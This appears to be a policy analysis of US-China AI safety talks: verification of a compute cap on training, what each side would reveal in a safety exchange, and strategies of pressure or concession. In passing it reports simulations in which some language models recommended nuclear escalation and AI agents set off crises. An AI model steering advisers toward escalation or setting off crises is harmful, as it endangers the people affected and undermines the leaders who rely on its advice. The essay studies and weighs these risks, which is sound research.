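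AI advice could also push leaders toward escalation. War on the Rocks cites research in which some language models, including one from DeepSeek, were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. The simulations had no real consequences, and no public evidence shows that either government has consulted a language model about a nuclear launch. Still, the research is a good reason to test such a system thoroughly before any adviser relies on it.

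A hotline is of little use after a warning of an attack. If Washington asked Beijing whether it had launched missiles, Beijing would say no whether or not it had, so Washington would learn almost nothing from the answer. Advance notice of a launch is much more useful, because a government planning a surprise attack would be very unlikely to give it.

The notice has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket off Norway that resembled an American submarine-launched missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase used to authorize a nuclear strike. The rocket carried scientific instruments, and Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the message to the radar crews. An AI warning that reached China's foreign ministry and stayed there would not help the engineers running a power grid either.

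Nuclear risk may be one of the easier subjects to raise with Beijing. Kimmel polled people who had taken part in official US-China dialogues under Obama, Trump and Biden about 12 possible topics for AI talks. They gave better than even odds of productive talks to only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The respondents were experienced negotiators with good reason to be pessimistic, but the poll measures their opinions, not what Beijing would accept.

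China has also sent a useful warning while refusing to hold talks. In September 2024, two months after suspending the nuclear talks, it gave the United States advance notice of an intercontinental missile test over the Pacific. The Pentagon called this a step in the right direction. No agreement between the two countries requires such notices, so China sent this one voluntarily.

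## What rivals can agree without trust, and how it can be checked

Foreign radars could check whether the missile China tested in September 2024 flew as its notice had announced. Few promises about AI would be so easy to check. The fourth premise of the case against negotiating is that the United States could not verify that China was keeping an agreement. That matters little if breaking a promise would hurt China itself, but if breaking it could win China the AI race, even good verification might detect the violation too late.

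### Six measures, from least to most demanding

| Measure | What each side reveals | What a cheat would gain | Would the other side see a breach? | Does keeping the rule pay without enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | That it lost control of a system, and some of the logs | Less embarrassment, or cover for an attack | Often, if the damage is abroad; rarely, if it is at home | Usually for the government, less so for the company at fault |
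| Exchange of testing practices | How it looks for dangerous abilities, and perhaps what it misses | Free lessons | Thin answers are obvious, false ones less so | Yes, while both sides learn something |
| Shared definitions of dangerous capabilities | Which abilities worry it | Almost nothing | There is nothing to breach until a rule uses the definition | Yes |
| Joint action against nonstate misuse | Some intelligence, and how its safeguards work | Cheaper models, and hackers it can still hire | Yes for published models, seldom for tolerated hackers | Mostly, because terrorists and criminals threaten both |
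| Declared limits on military use | A little about doctrine and command | Faster weapons | Hardly ever before a war | Yes for nuclear launch; otherwise only while human control costs little |
| Cap or pause on training | Its chips, data centers and training records | Possibly the lead in AI | Perhaps at known sites, perhaps not at hidden ones | Only if it fears an accident more than losing the race |

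The order is a matter of judgment. Someone who worries mainly about leaks might put shared definitions first, since they reveal little. Two governments could agree, for example, that a model is dangerous if it can hack into a power company without human help. This definition wouldn't restrain either government, but it would help them avoid a later argument about what a promise covered, like the one over the M-11 missiles.

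Rules against misuse are easier for Washington to check than they look. In December 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed that each government make its own companies restrict access to advanced biology models, according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*. He also wants Beijing to stop its companies' models from automating cyberattacks. American officials can download most Chinese models and test what they will do. Beijing couldn't check the leading American models as easily, because their weights are private and their developers don't serve users in China.

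Testing a model after its weights are published has a serious drawback, because nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them. Users can also strip out safeguards with a little extra training. A useful rule would therefore have to cover what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do, and developers would have to test both before release.

It is much harder to check whether a government is protecting hackers. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged employees of a Chinese company, i-Soon, with breaking into computers for China's security ministries, among others. A government that hires hackers may not want to stop them from doing other jobs.

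Limits on military use are nearly impossible to check in peacetime. A drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons has the same weakness, but it may hold without inspectors because neither president wants a computer to start a nuclear war.

### What satellites could count

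IANS reported that the 17 Democratic senators who want a verified agreement compared negotiating one to arms talks with the Soviet Union, which produced ways to check compliance despite the two countries' differences. The history supports their comparison on some points.

The first limits on American and Soviet missiles, in 1972, relied on what each country could observe from outside, mostly by satellite. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. The negotiators limited missile silos and submarine launch tubes because satellites could count them. They did not limit warheads, which were out of sight inside the missiles, and both countries went on fitting several warheads to one missile without breaking the agreement. Later negotiators agreed that if a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that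 type would count as having them.

Satellites can photograph a large data center's building, cooling equipment and power lines, but they can't show what the chips inside are computing, much as they can't show what is inside a missile silo. Negotiators could borrow the counting rule and treat every big cluster of AI chips as if it were training a frontier model unless its owner proved otherwise.

Senator Jim Banks is right that adversaries violated nuclear agreements. The Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. American satellites spotted it in 1983, years before it could have operated, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation and tore the radar down. Verification worked in this case by the standard that Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, gave the Senate in 1988. He said verification was good enough if it caught a militarily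 significant violation in time to deny the cheat any benefit.

Biological weapons are a closer parallel to AI. The 1972 convention that bans them has no inspections, and the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret program, partly inside civilian institutes. Western governments learned how big it was from a scientist who defected in 1989.

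The destruction of software is also harder to verify. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's missiles being cut up or blown up, and those missiles were gone for good. A frontier model fits on a few disks, and no inspector can prove that its owner kept no copy. Nitze's standard therefore requires catching a forbidden model before or during its training.

China has never let American inspectors count its warheads, but it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and international inspectors visit its chemical plants. That treaty lets the host country protect trade secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers, provided the inspectors can still do their job. Beijing therefore accepts some foreign inspections, though it may well be stricter about the data centers its intelligence services use.

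### How to check a limit on training

Suppose the two governments capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report their runs. The remaining numbers are illustrative. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run at the cap takes about 69 million chip-hours. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 chips, which would draw about 45 megawatts including cooling.

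Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined how to verify such a cap when a well-funded government wants to cheat. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has campaigned for an international halt to advanced AI, so they had some reason to hope for encouraging results. They still found that the vast majority of methods needed years of research before they could be used. Their most encouraging finding was that physical access could often substitute for missing technology.

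Inspectors could start **counting chips** at once. They would visit declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. But they would miss undeclared chips. Andrew Lohn estimates that billions of dollars' worth of chips have already been smuggled into China. At about $30,000 each, $1 billion worth is around 33,000 chips, enough for the forbidden training run.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips from the factory than search for secret data centers, because few factories can make the chips. This works best if all of those factories cooperate. China now makes AI chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well.

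**Locating chips.** A server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. If the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers from the server, because nothing travels faster than light. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away but can't make it look closer. But he can extract the secret key that identifies the chip and have another machine answer in its place.

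Part of this already exists, as Nvidia was reported in December 2025 to have built optional software that estimates which country a chip is in. Compulsory tracking is politically harder. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "back doors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. Chinese officials might accept a tracking device that their own engineers had helped design, but probably not one that came preinstalled in an American product.

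**Watching power and buildings.** Epoch AI, a research group, already estimates the size of large data centers from satellite images and building permits. A single site drawing 45 megawatts is hard to hide, but a cheater could split the training run among seven sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 7 megawatts, as many ordinary data centers do, and together they would finish in about 12 weeks if the distance between them didn't slow the training.

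Training a model across distant sites is currently much less efficient, because the chips have to keep exchanging updates. But developers are getting better at it. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread over three continents. That model was tiny by frontier standards, but a government under a cap would have a strong reason to improve the method.

In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Khanna says inspectors at data centers can tell whether a model is being trained or used for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Researchers Scher and Thiergart are less confident. They think classifying a chip's work from outside measurements such as power use is probably difficult if the owner is trying to deceive the inspector. It could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code to learn what each kind of work looks like.

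They are more hopeful about restricting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. If the chips write 100,000 words or word fragments a second, at about 4 bytes each, they need to send out only 0.4 megabytes a second. To join other groups in training a model with a trillion parameters, they would have to send about 2 terabytes for each full update, which would take 58 days at that rate, or 14 hours if the developer compressed the update a hundredfold. Inspectors would need to visit and check the cabling, but wouldn't need to see any code. The limit would also block services that send out a lot of data, such as video, so a cheat might claim to be running one of those to get a faster link.

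**Inspecting training records.** A data center would log what its chips did, and inspectors would re-run a random sample of the entries to see whether they got the same results. Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of this in 2023 in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Suppose a forbidden training run used about 8% of a year's chip-hours at a center with 100,000 chips. If every false entry failed its test, inspectors who re-ran 50 random entries would have a 98% chance of hitting at least one. If the cheater spread the run across ten such centers and the inspectors still re-ran only 50 entries in all, their chance would fall to about a third.

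To do this, inspectors need a computer that both governments trust not to leak the owner's code. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order," and nobody has built one for this purpose. Inspectors also can't use records to learn about chips that aren't in them.

Some recent Nvidia chips can run approved code while hiding it from the machine's operator. Inspectors could use this to test a model without seeing its weights. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand a determined government. Later work supported them in October 2025, when academic researchers extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

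A more ambitious proposal would put a separate secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a casing that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the work its owner had declared, or limit which other chips that chip could exchange data with. No such device existed yet, but Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

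Insiders could expose a violation, since a large training run involves many engineers and any of them might talk. If 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, there is an 87% chance that it comes out. If each has a 0.1% chance, the total falls to 18%. The chance per person in China is likely to be near the lower figure, or below it, because the penalties for revealing state secrets are severe. Intelligence agencies face the same problem. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012. American agencies may have better ways of detecting violations by now, but they can't describe them publicly to persuade a skeptical senator.

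No single method is reliable, so researchers want to combine them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification. One is on the chip, others use separate devices such as taps on network cables, and the rest depend on people. If three independent methods each had an even chance of catching a violation, a cheat would escape all three only one time in eight. In practice the methods would be less independent, because a government that keeps inspectors out of a building defeats several of them at once.

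Better training techniques would also weaken the cap over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a quarter as many in 16 months. A hidden site with 5,000 chips could then train an equivalent model in under five months instead of 19. The two governments would have to keep negotiating lower caps.

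David Sacks is therefore right that "we can't verify" a training cap as things stand. Without inspectors in China, Washington could see most of the biggest sites but could not rule out a large training run on smuggled or scattered chips. Inspectors would considerably improve the odds of detecting one. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements, even at short notice, if they had enough political will, but that is a big condition. Sacks's objection depends on what Beijing and Washington would each allow foreigners to see.

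### What a safety exchange gives away

Revealing information to the other side is risky. Critics of talks worry that American experts who discuss safety will teach their Chinese counterparts how to build better models, and sometimes that would happen.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) compares four areas of safety research by the risks of cooperation, such as advancing dangerous abilities or exposing secrets. It rates research on verification and shared safety protocols as more suitable. Testing models for their ability to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons is more delicate, because a good test contains sensitive information about the weapons. For example, a question about the hardest step in making a pathogen reveals which step that is to anyone who sees the test.

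The United States and the Soviet Union set a good precedent for sharing work on verification. In 1988 American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada, to test methods for checking a limit on the size of such explosions. The limit took effect in 1990. Joint work is especially useful for AI because neither government will trust a monitoring device that the other designed alone.

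Singer proposes limits for the more delicate area of model testing. The two sides could discuss how to organize a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. They should not explain how they prompt models to reveal sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge they feed into models in fields such as biology. He also wants the government to consult American developers beforehand, since an official may not notice that an innocent-sounding detail is a trade secret. As Singer acknowledges, the developers have commercial interests, and they might label more things secret than they need to.

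Even with these limits, if American testers describe ten kinds of dangerous behavior they look for, a Chinese listener can guess that they might miss an eleventh. But much of the field already publishes its methods.

Access to a model is different from advice on testing one. Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Anthropic had given access to organizations that wanted to repair their software before attackers could exploit it. That group grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries but included no Chinese ones.

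The refusal is easy to defend, because anyone who can use Mythos to find flaws in their own systems can also use it to find flaws in other people's. A Chinese user could also have used its outputs to train another model. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep Chinese access to such models off the agenda, but they grant that it might help Chinese institutions defend themselves.

But the repairs can be shared without sharing Mythos. Chinese and American companies use much of the same open-source software, so when its maintainers fix a flaw, users in both countries can install the fix. The fix also reveals to a careful reader where the flaw was, so anyone who is slow to install it is briefly worse off. Sharing repairs was one of the two topics that looked promising in Kimmel's poll.

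### Comparing the proposals

MacCarthy and Schonander ask for the least. Their non-negotiated exchange wouldn't even aim for shared norms, so either side could leave and lose little. They suggest each side might also commit to contacting the other between meetings if something urgent happened, which is a small step toward incident notification.

But the proposal to compare test methods doesn't address the worst problem. If both countries are racing toward AI they can't control, they may see the danger sooner by comparing methods, but that won't slow either of them down.

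Singer's agenda is just as narrow but requires more agreement at the start, because he wants both sides to accept that the most extreme risks are real and that managing them is in their common interest. He would begin with testing, which he compares to crash tests for cars, though he notes that AI models keep changing after release in ways that cars don't. He rejects easing chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Washington would find such a trade very hard to police, because it could not get the chips back and could not easily check whether China was keeping its promises.

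The senators' letter, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, demands the most of the three. Besides verified standards for frontier models, it calls for monitoring and for human control of autonomous systems, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Officials could soon check a standard for published models, but the mutual pause that the senators want Trump to consider would need nearly all the methods for a training cap. The senators also said that talks with Beijing should not delay stronger safeguards at home, IANS reported. Acting at home first makes sense for verification too, because many of the same methods work on American companies. If Washington tried them on American data centers, it would learn which ones fail before relying on them in China.

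Khanna wants a treaty. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP advertised a September 23 hearing as the first in Congress on a "binding, enforceable, and verifiable" agreement about catastrophic AI risks. Khanna convened the virtual event himself, and it does not appear in *Hearings*, the full committee's official list.

The published testimony adds little about verification and doesn't explain what an inspector should look for in a Chinese data center. Revell (2026), in *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*, reports that Miriam Vogel, who runs the nonprofit EqualAI, urged companies to govern AI systems from design through use and cited simulations in which ordinary AI agents set off crises. Her argument supports domestic rules and helps answer the claim that safety always slows development.

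At another unofficial hearing in December, Khanna listed his terms: a global pause on self-improving AI, another on artificial general intelligence, mandatory kill switches, mandatory audits and "robust verification." The pause on self-improving AI may be the hardest to check. Khanna describes it as AI that trains itself without people, and said in September that it was beyond current technology, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. But AI could take over research gradually, with agents writing code and running small experiments. Much of that work would look like inference from outside, so even an inspector who could reliably spot a big training run might miss it. The two governments would also have to agree on how much human involvement is enough.

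Khanna conceded in December that a comprehensive treaty "will not happen tomorrow." A more achievable part of his program got less attention. In late September he wrote to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, asking whether they would permit independent inspections and join American experts in technical working groups on verification, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*. The working groups fit what Bucknall and colleagues recommend, and they could begin without a treaty. None of the three companies had answered his earlier letter, which asked them to slow down, by its deadline. Chinese companies are unlikely to open their data centers because an American congressman asks, but American officials could propose the same working groups to Beijing in the AI dialogue.

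## Whether talks need pressure on China to work

American and Chinese experts could study verification together without either country giving up anything important. But Beijing would have to give something up to accept a limit on frontier models, and people who favor talks disagree about how to persuade it. Some want the United States to widen its lead first, or threaten to. Others want to keep chips and trade out of the talks, because they think pressure will convince Beijing that safety is an excuse for holding China back.

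### Why a weaker side might refuse a good deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when a settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A country that is growing stronger can promise to respect today's terms, but later it will be able to demand better ones, and no court can make it keep its word. Its rival may foresee this and prefer to fight now.

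Some concessions leave the side that makes them less able to resist the next demand. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared he would use them to take more. Similarly, a country that gives up computing power loses some of its ability to punish a broken promise.

In a 1998 article, Fearon argued that the longer an agreement is likely to last, the more each side gains by holding out for better terms. A government that expects to catch up has an especially good reason to wait.

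Suppose Beijing can sign a limit now or wait two years, and cares about the next ten years. Signing now is worth only 30 a year to Beijing (the numbers are illustrative), because China is behind and has to accept poor terms. There is also a chance *b* that Washington drops the deal after two years, leaving China with 15 a year from then on. If Beijing waits, it gets 20 a year for the first two years. After that it gets 50 a year if it has caught up, which has probability *p*, and 25 a year if it hasn't.

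Signing is worth 300 − 120*b* and waiting is worth 240 + 200*p*, so Beijing signs if

*p* < 0.3 − 0.6*b*

If Beijing is sure Washington will keep the deal, it signs when its chance of catching up is below 30%. If it sees a 25% chance that Washington will walk away, its chance of catching up has to be below 15%. If it sees a 50% chance that Washington will walk away, it never signs, however unlikely it is to catch up.

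Better terms make a large difference. If the deal is worth 40 a year instead of 30, Beijing signs whenever *p* and *b* add up to less than 80%. Pressure can lower *p*, but Beijing won't sign if the pressure also makes it expect a broken promise.

### Widening the gap first

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wants narrow safety talks combined with "maximum pressure". His argument runs like this:

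1. Washington closes the loopholes in its export controls.
2. Chinese developers lose computing power, and the American lead grows from eight months to 18 or 24.
3. Beijing stops expecting to catch up and starts to see American AI as a grave threat.
4. It accepts limits on its own AI to get even modest limits on America's.
5. It keeps them because it fears that Washington would catch it cheating and punish it.

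McGuire expects the talks to build relationships for a later negotiation, but not to change Beijing's mind on their own. He sees only two other ways to get an agreement: letting China catch up and hoping for the best, or waiting for an AI disaster that frightens Beijing into cooperating.

To support the second step, McGuire writes that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year. He gives no source. In a December 2025 study, he estimated that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

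A rough calculation suggests that McGuire's figure is plausible, though possibly a little low. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei hoped to make up to 1.6 million AI dies, the pieces of silicon inside the chips, in 2026. That would be enough for 800,000 of its best chips at the time, which used two dies each, with about the computing power of 280,000 Nvidia B200s. This is 2% of American output if American firms produce the equivalent of 14 million B200s this year, and 4% if they produce 7 million. Other Chinese makers would add to the total, and missed targets would reduce it.

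But Chinese developers also buy, rent and smuggle American chips. Before the November rules, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented overseas data centers would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). If Washington stopped both completely, China would lose almost 40% of that forecast computing power.

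Even that might not widen the gap as much as McGuire hopes. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold growth, a developer that loses 40% of its computing power falls about four months further behind, which would increase the American lead from eight months to twelve. China would have to lose about 70% of its computing power for the lead to reach 18 months, and about 87% for it to reach 24. McGuire also wants to end legal chip sales and restrict chipmaking technology, so his full program could widen the gap more. But distillation lets Chinese developers make up some of the loss without many chips.

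The later steps run into the commitment problem. McGuire explains why China would keep its promises to a much stronger America, but not why America would keep its own. *Racing to the precipice* uses a model to show that a leader can be more cautious when it is far ahead, so a larger lead would mean Washington gives up less by keeping its word. But it would also leave Beijing with few ways to punish Washington for breaking the deal. McGuire suggests modest limits on America, which would help because Washington would gain less by escaping them.

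Beijing would also see the gap widening and could react before it reached 24 months. When Washington announced new chip rules in November 2026, shares in China's largest chipmaker rose by as much as 9%, because investors expected more demand for domestic chips. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told The Business Times that China's priority was to "wean the country off the US within the next two to three years".

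The Cold War partly supports McGuire's argument. He points out that Washington and Moscow agreed on nothing substantive about nuclear weapons until the Cuban missile crisis, then signed the hotline agreement and a partial test ban within a year. (The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned nuclear explosions there, is a small exception.) But the United States had seven or eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union in 1962, and that superiority did not bring limits on missiles. Moscow acted as if it expected to catch up and was willing to wait. It spent the rest of the decade building more missiles, and by the time it accepted a limit in 1972, it had more land-based launchers than the United States. McGuire could reply that nobody could deny the Soviet Union the materials for missiles, whereas the United States and its allies can deny China the best chips, though his strategy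 depends on whether they can do so for years.

### Offering to stop

In October 2026, Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, written with Simon Goldstein, started from the premise that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. (A pacing deal limits how fast AI advances.) The two conclude that Washington must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests an exchange in which America gives up the pressure as its part of the bargain. An exchange of that kind would work like this:

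1. Washington shows that it can slow Chinese AI much more than it does now, most obviously by cutting off computing power.
2. It offers not to, provided that both countries accept a shared pace.
3. Beijing compares a future of being held back with one in which it stays close to the United States, and prefers the second.
4. Both keep the deal because either could go back to what it was doing before.

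In the example, Salib and Goldstein's strategy lowers China's chance of catching up without a deal, as McGuire's does, but also offers Beijing better terms. If Beijing sees a 50% chance of catching up and a 25% chance that Washington will drop the deal, it refuses a deal worth 30 a year but accepts one worth 40. Their strategy therefore doesn't require Beijing to be nearly as pessimistic about catching up as McGuire's does.

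The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat to punish someone for taking another step works only with an assurance that he won't be punished if he stops. Washington might struggle with both the threat and the assurance.

Threatening to restrict ordinary trade with China is risky because China can make threats of its own. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* recounts that the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, and China answered the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths. Washington then suspended its rule for a year as part of trade negotiations, as Hill's *White House Announces One-Year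 Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) reports. Seth's *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026) reports a warning from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the United States would retaliate against any attempt to "weaponise supply chains". But the 2025 episode suggests that Beijing can make Washington back down too. Threatening ordinary trade would invite the same response and raise prices for Americans.

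The assurance that pressure will ease may be harder to give. A president who promised this would need support from Congress, and Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to push for stricter chip controls, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Americans also face the commitment problem, because if the deal let China catch up, Washington would have to rely on China's restraint without having a lead over it.

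Renting out computing power could help with both parts. Washington can't take back a chip after a Chinese company has bought it, but it can order an American data center to cut off a Chinese customer. Access to American data centers is therefore a reward that Washington can withdraw if China breaks the deal, though Beijing may dislike it for that reason.

Trading away a threat has a precedent. In 1979 NATO said it would put new American missiles in Western Europe unless Moscow agreed to limit its own missiles. The American missiles began to arrive in late 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. They returned in 1985, and two years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their missiles of that class. The agreement probably owed much to a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. It also took eight years, which is longer than negotiators will have for AI if it keeps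 improving at its present speed.

### Slowing down with the controls in place

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to slow AI development and keep the export controls. His September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the controls as one of several ways to widen the American lead. American developers could then use some of that lead to work on safety while Washington seeks Chinese cooperation on a worldwide slowdown.

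The first part doesn't require Beijing's consent, which is an advantage over the other strategies, but it does require a bigger lead. If American developers went at half speed while Chinese developers kept up the old American pace, an eight-month lead would be gone in 16 months and a 24-month lead in four years. (Chinese developers who rely on distillation would slow down too, because the American models they copy would improve more slowly.) Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits export controls, along with American and allied innovation, for the democracies' lead in computing power, so the company has reason to think that lead would shrink without the controls.

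The worldwide slowdown requires Beijing's consent, but Amodei offers Beijing little in return. China would have to slow down while the controls stayed in place, which looks much like accepting second place permanently. His language also made the offer hard to accept. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to The Straits Times, complains that Amodei called China authoritarian and a "grave danger" while hoping it would negotiate. Falcucci concedes that the controls may be sound, but he would emphasize them less and start from what both countries stand to lose, as the American and Soviet arms talks did. He cites a study in which hostile descriptions of a rival made the public less willing to cooperate with it, though he admits that the study did not test political leaders. China's state press responded angrily to Amodei, which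 is more direct evidence for Falcucci's point.

Amodei's earlier writing probably didn't help. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, his June essay presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to cut itself off from autocracies.

### The lead as a reason to talk

Bessent claims that China is willing to talk because the United States is ahead in AI. Lawder reports that in May 2026 he said he did not think there would be any talks if China led. On this view, the United States only has to keep its lead for talks to continue.

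The American lead can't be the whole explanation, because the United States was also ahead in May 2024, when Chinese diplomats in Geneva dismissed its concerns as academic. The most likely additional reason is that AI models became more capable between the two meetings. Mythos showed that an AI system could find flaws in the software that China depends on. If a Chinese company had built Mythos, Washington would presumably have asked for talks instead.

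During the Cold War, Moscow accepted missile limits only after it had caught up, which also seems to conflict with Bessent's claim unless talking and signing a limit are separate decisions. A government that is behind has good reason to talk, because it may learn what its rival can do and gives up nothing, but it has less reason to sign a limit that may keep it behind. In 2026 Beijing agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel but to no limit on its models, which fits this description. The US lead may be enough for the talks Bessent wants but not for the agreement that McGuire and Salib want.

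### Leaving chips out of the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander reject the search for leverage. They object that McGuire treats the dialogue like arms control, as a negotiation over limits. They would not consider a deal in which China got better chips in exchange for restricting its open models, and they think Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI. Catherine Thorbecke also argues in The Korea Times that governments shouldn't trade tariff truces and chip access for safety promises.

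This approach avoids the commitment problem because neither side gives up anything it would need back if the other cheated. A government that learns a better way to test its models can use it whatever its rival does. For the same reason, the approach can't produce a limit that either side doesn't want. It also depends on Beijing's willingness to keep the subjects separate, because China could cancel a meeting over chips even if Washington left them off the agenda.

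McGuire disagrees with MacCarthy and Schonander only about whether Washington should tighten the controls in order to change what Beijing will agree to. Both sides want chips kept out of the dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander also accept that people who want tighter controls can support safety talks, and they quote McGuire saying that even an escalation would not "preclude co-operation".

Beijing objects that new controls show bad faith and go against the two countries' common understandings. No published text from the summits includes a promise to end chip controls. But Bloomberg, as cited by The Business Times, describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals flowing. US officials complained that China was delivering rare earth magnets more slowly than they expected, so Washington could also accuse Beijing of not keeping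 its side of the bargain.

The objection is stronger against using controls as leverage. Washington tightened chip rules in December 2024, after one round of AI talks, and again in November 2026, after another. It didn't say either time what Beijing could do about AI safety to avoid the new rules. If Washington imposes controls however China behaves, they may still slow China down, but they give it no reason to behave differently.

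### January: chips for money

In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export certain advanced chips to China case by case, instead of refusing nearly all of them, according to Global Times. The conditions for approval included outside testing in the United States and a cap on how much a company could ship. The change followed Trump's announcement on December 8, 2025 that American companies could sell high-end chips to China if the U.S. government got 25% of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). Bauerle Danzman writes in *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026) that the administration had made a similar deal for weaker chips in August 2025 at 15%, after Trump first asked for 20%. She argues that such deals are displacing American technology policy.

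Washington gave up some of its leverage for money and asked for nothing on AI safety. Four months after it relaxed the rule, the two presidents agreed to resume AI talks. Mythos came between the two events and explains the timing better than the relaxed rule does, so the sequence is weak evidence that generosity worked better than pressure.

The change did show how little Beijing wanted the H200. Its internet regulator had told Chinese companies in 2025 not to buy from Nvidia, as ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* mentions, and orders stayed low after Washington allowed them. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping chips from that family to China, according to Infobae's *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026). An offer to sell more H200s, or a threat to stop, would therefore gain Washington little. The newest chips or chipmaking equipment might be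 worth more to Beijing. An analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that a bill in Congress to restrict sales of that equipment would be "a pretty big red line for China".

### November: new rules and a friendly summit

The rules that the Commerce Department released on November 16 target remote access to advanced American chips, which Chinese developers clearly did want. A supplier now needs a license to send these chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the center will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. That many chips would take more than ten years to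 finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations at the chip speed assumed earlier. Below that threshold, a Chinese company can still rent enough computing power to run a modest service, but not enough to train a frontier model.

Washington says its rules on remote access to advanced AI chips close a loophole, while Beijing calls them a new restriction. Beijing's view has some legal support. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service was not subject to export controls. The rules also have gaps, because Chinese companies may still rent computing capacity from data centers inside the United States.

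The department described the rules as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. So Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, also helped drive the new controls. The administration was doing roughly what McGuire recommends, though it did not go nearly as far as he would.

On November 17, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with the rules, but it also asked for a return to "consultation and cooperation", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. Two days later, the day the rules took effect, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen as planned, and the Chinese readout mentioned AI safety but not chips. On November 24, Beijing extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

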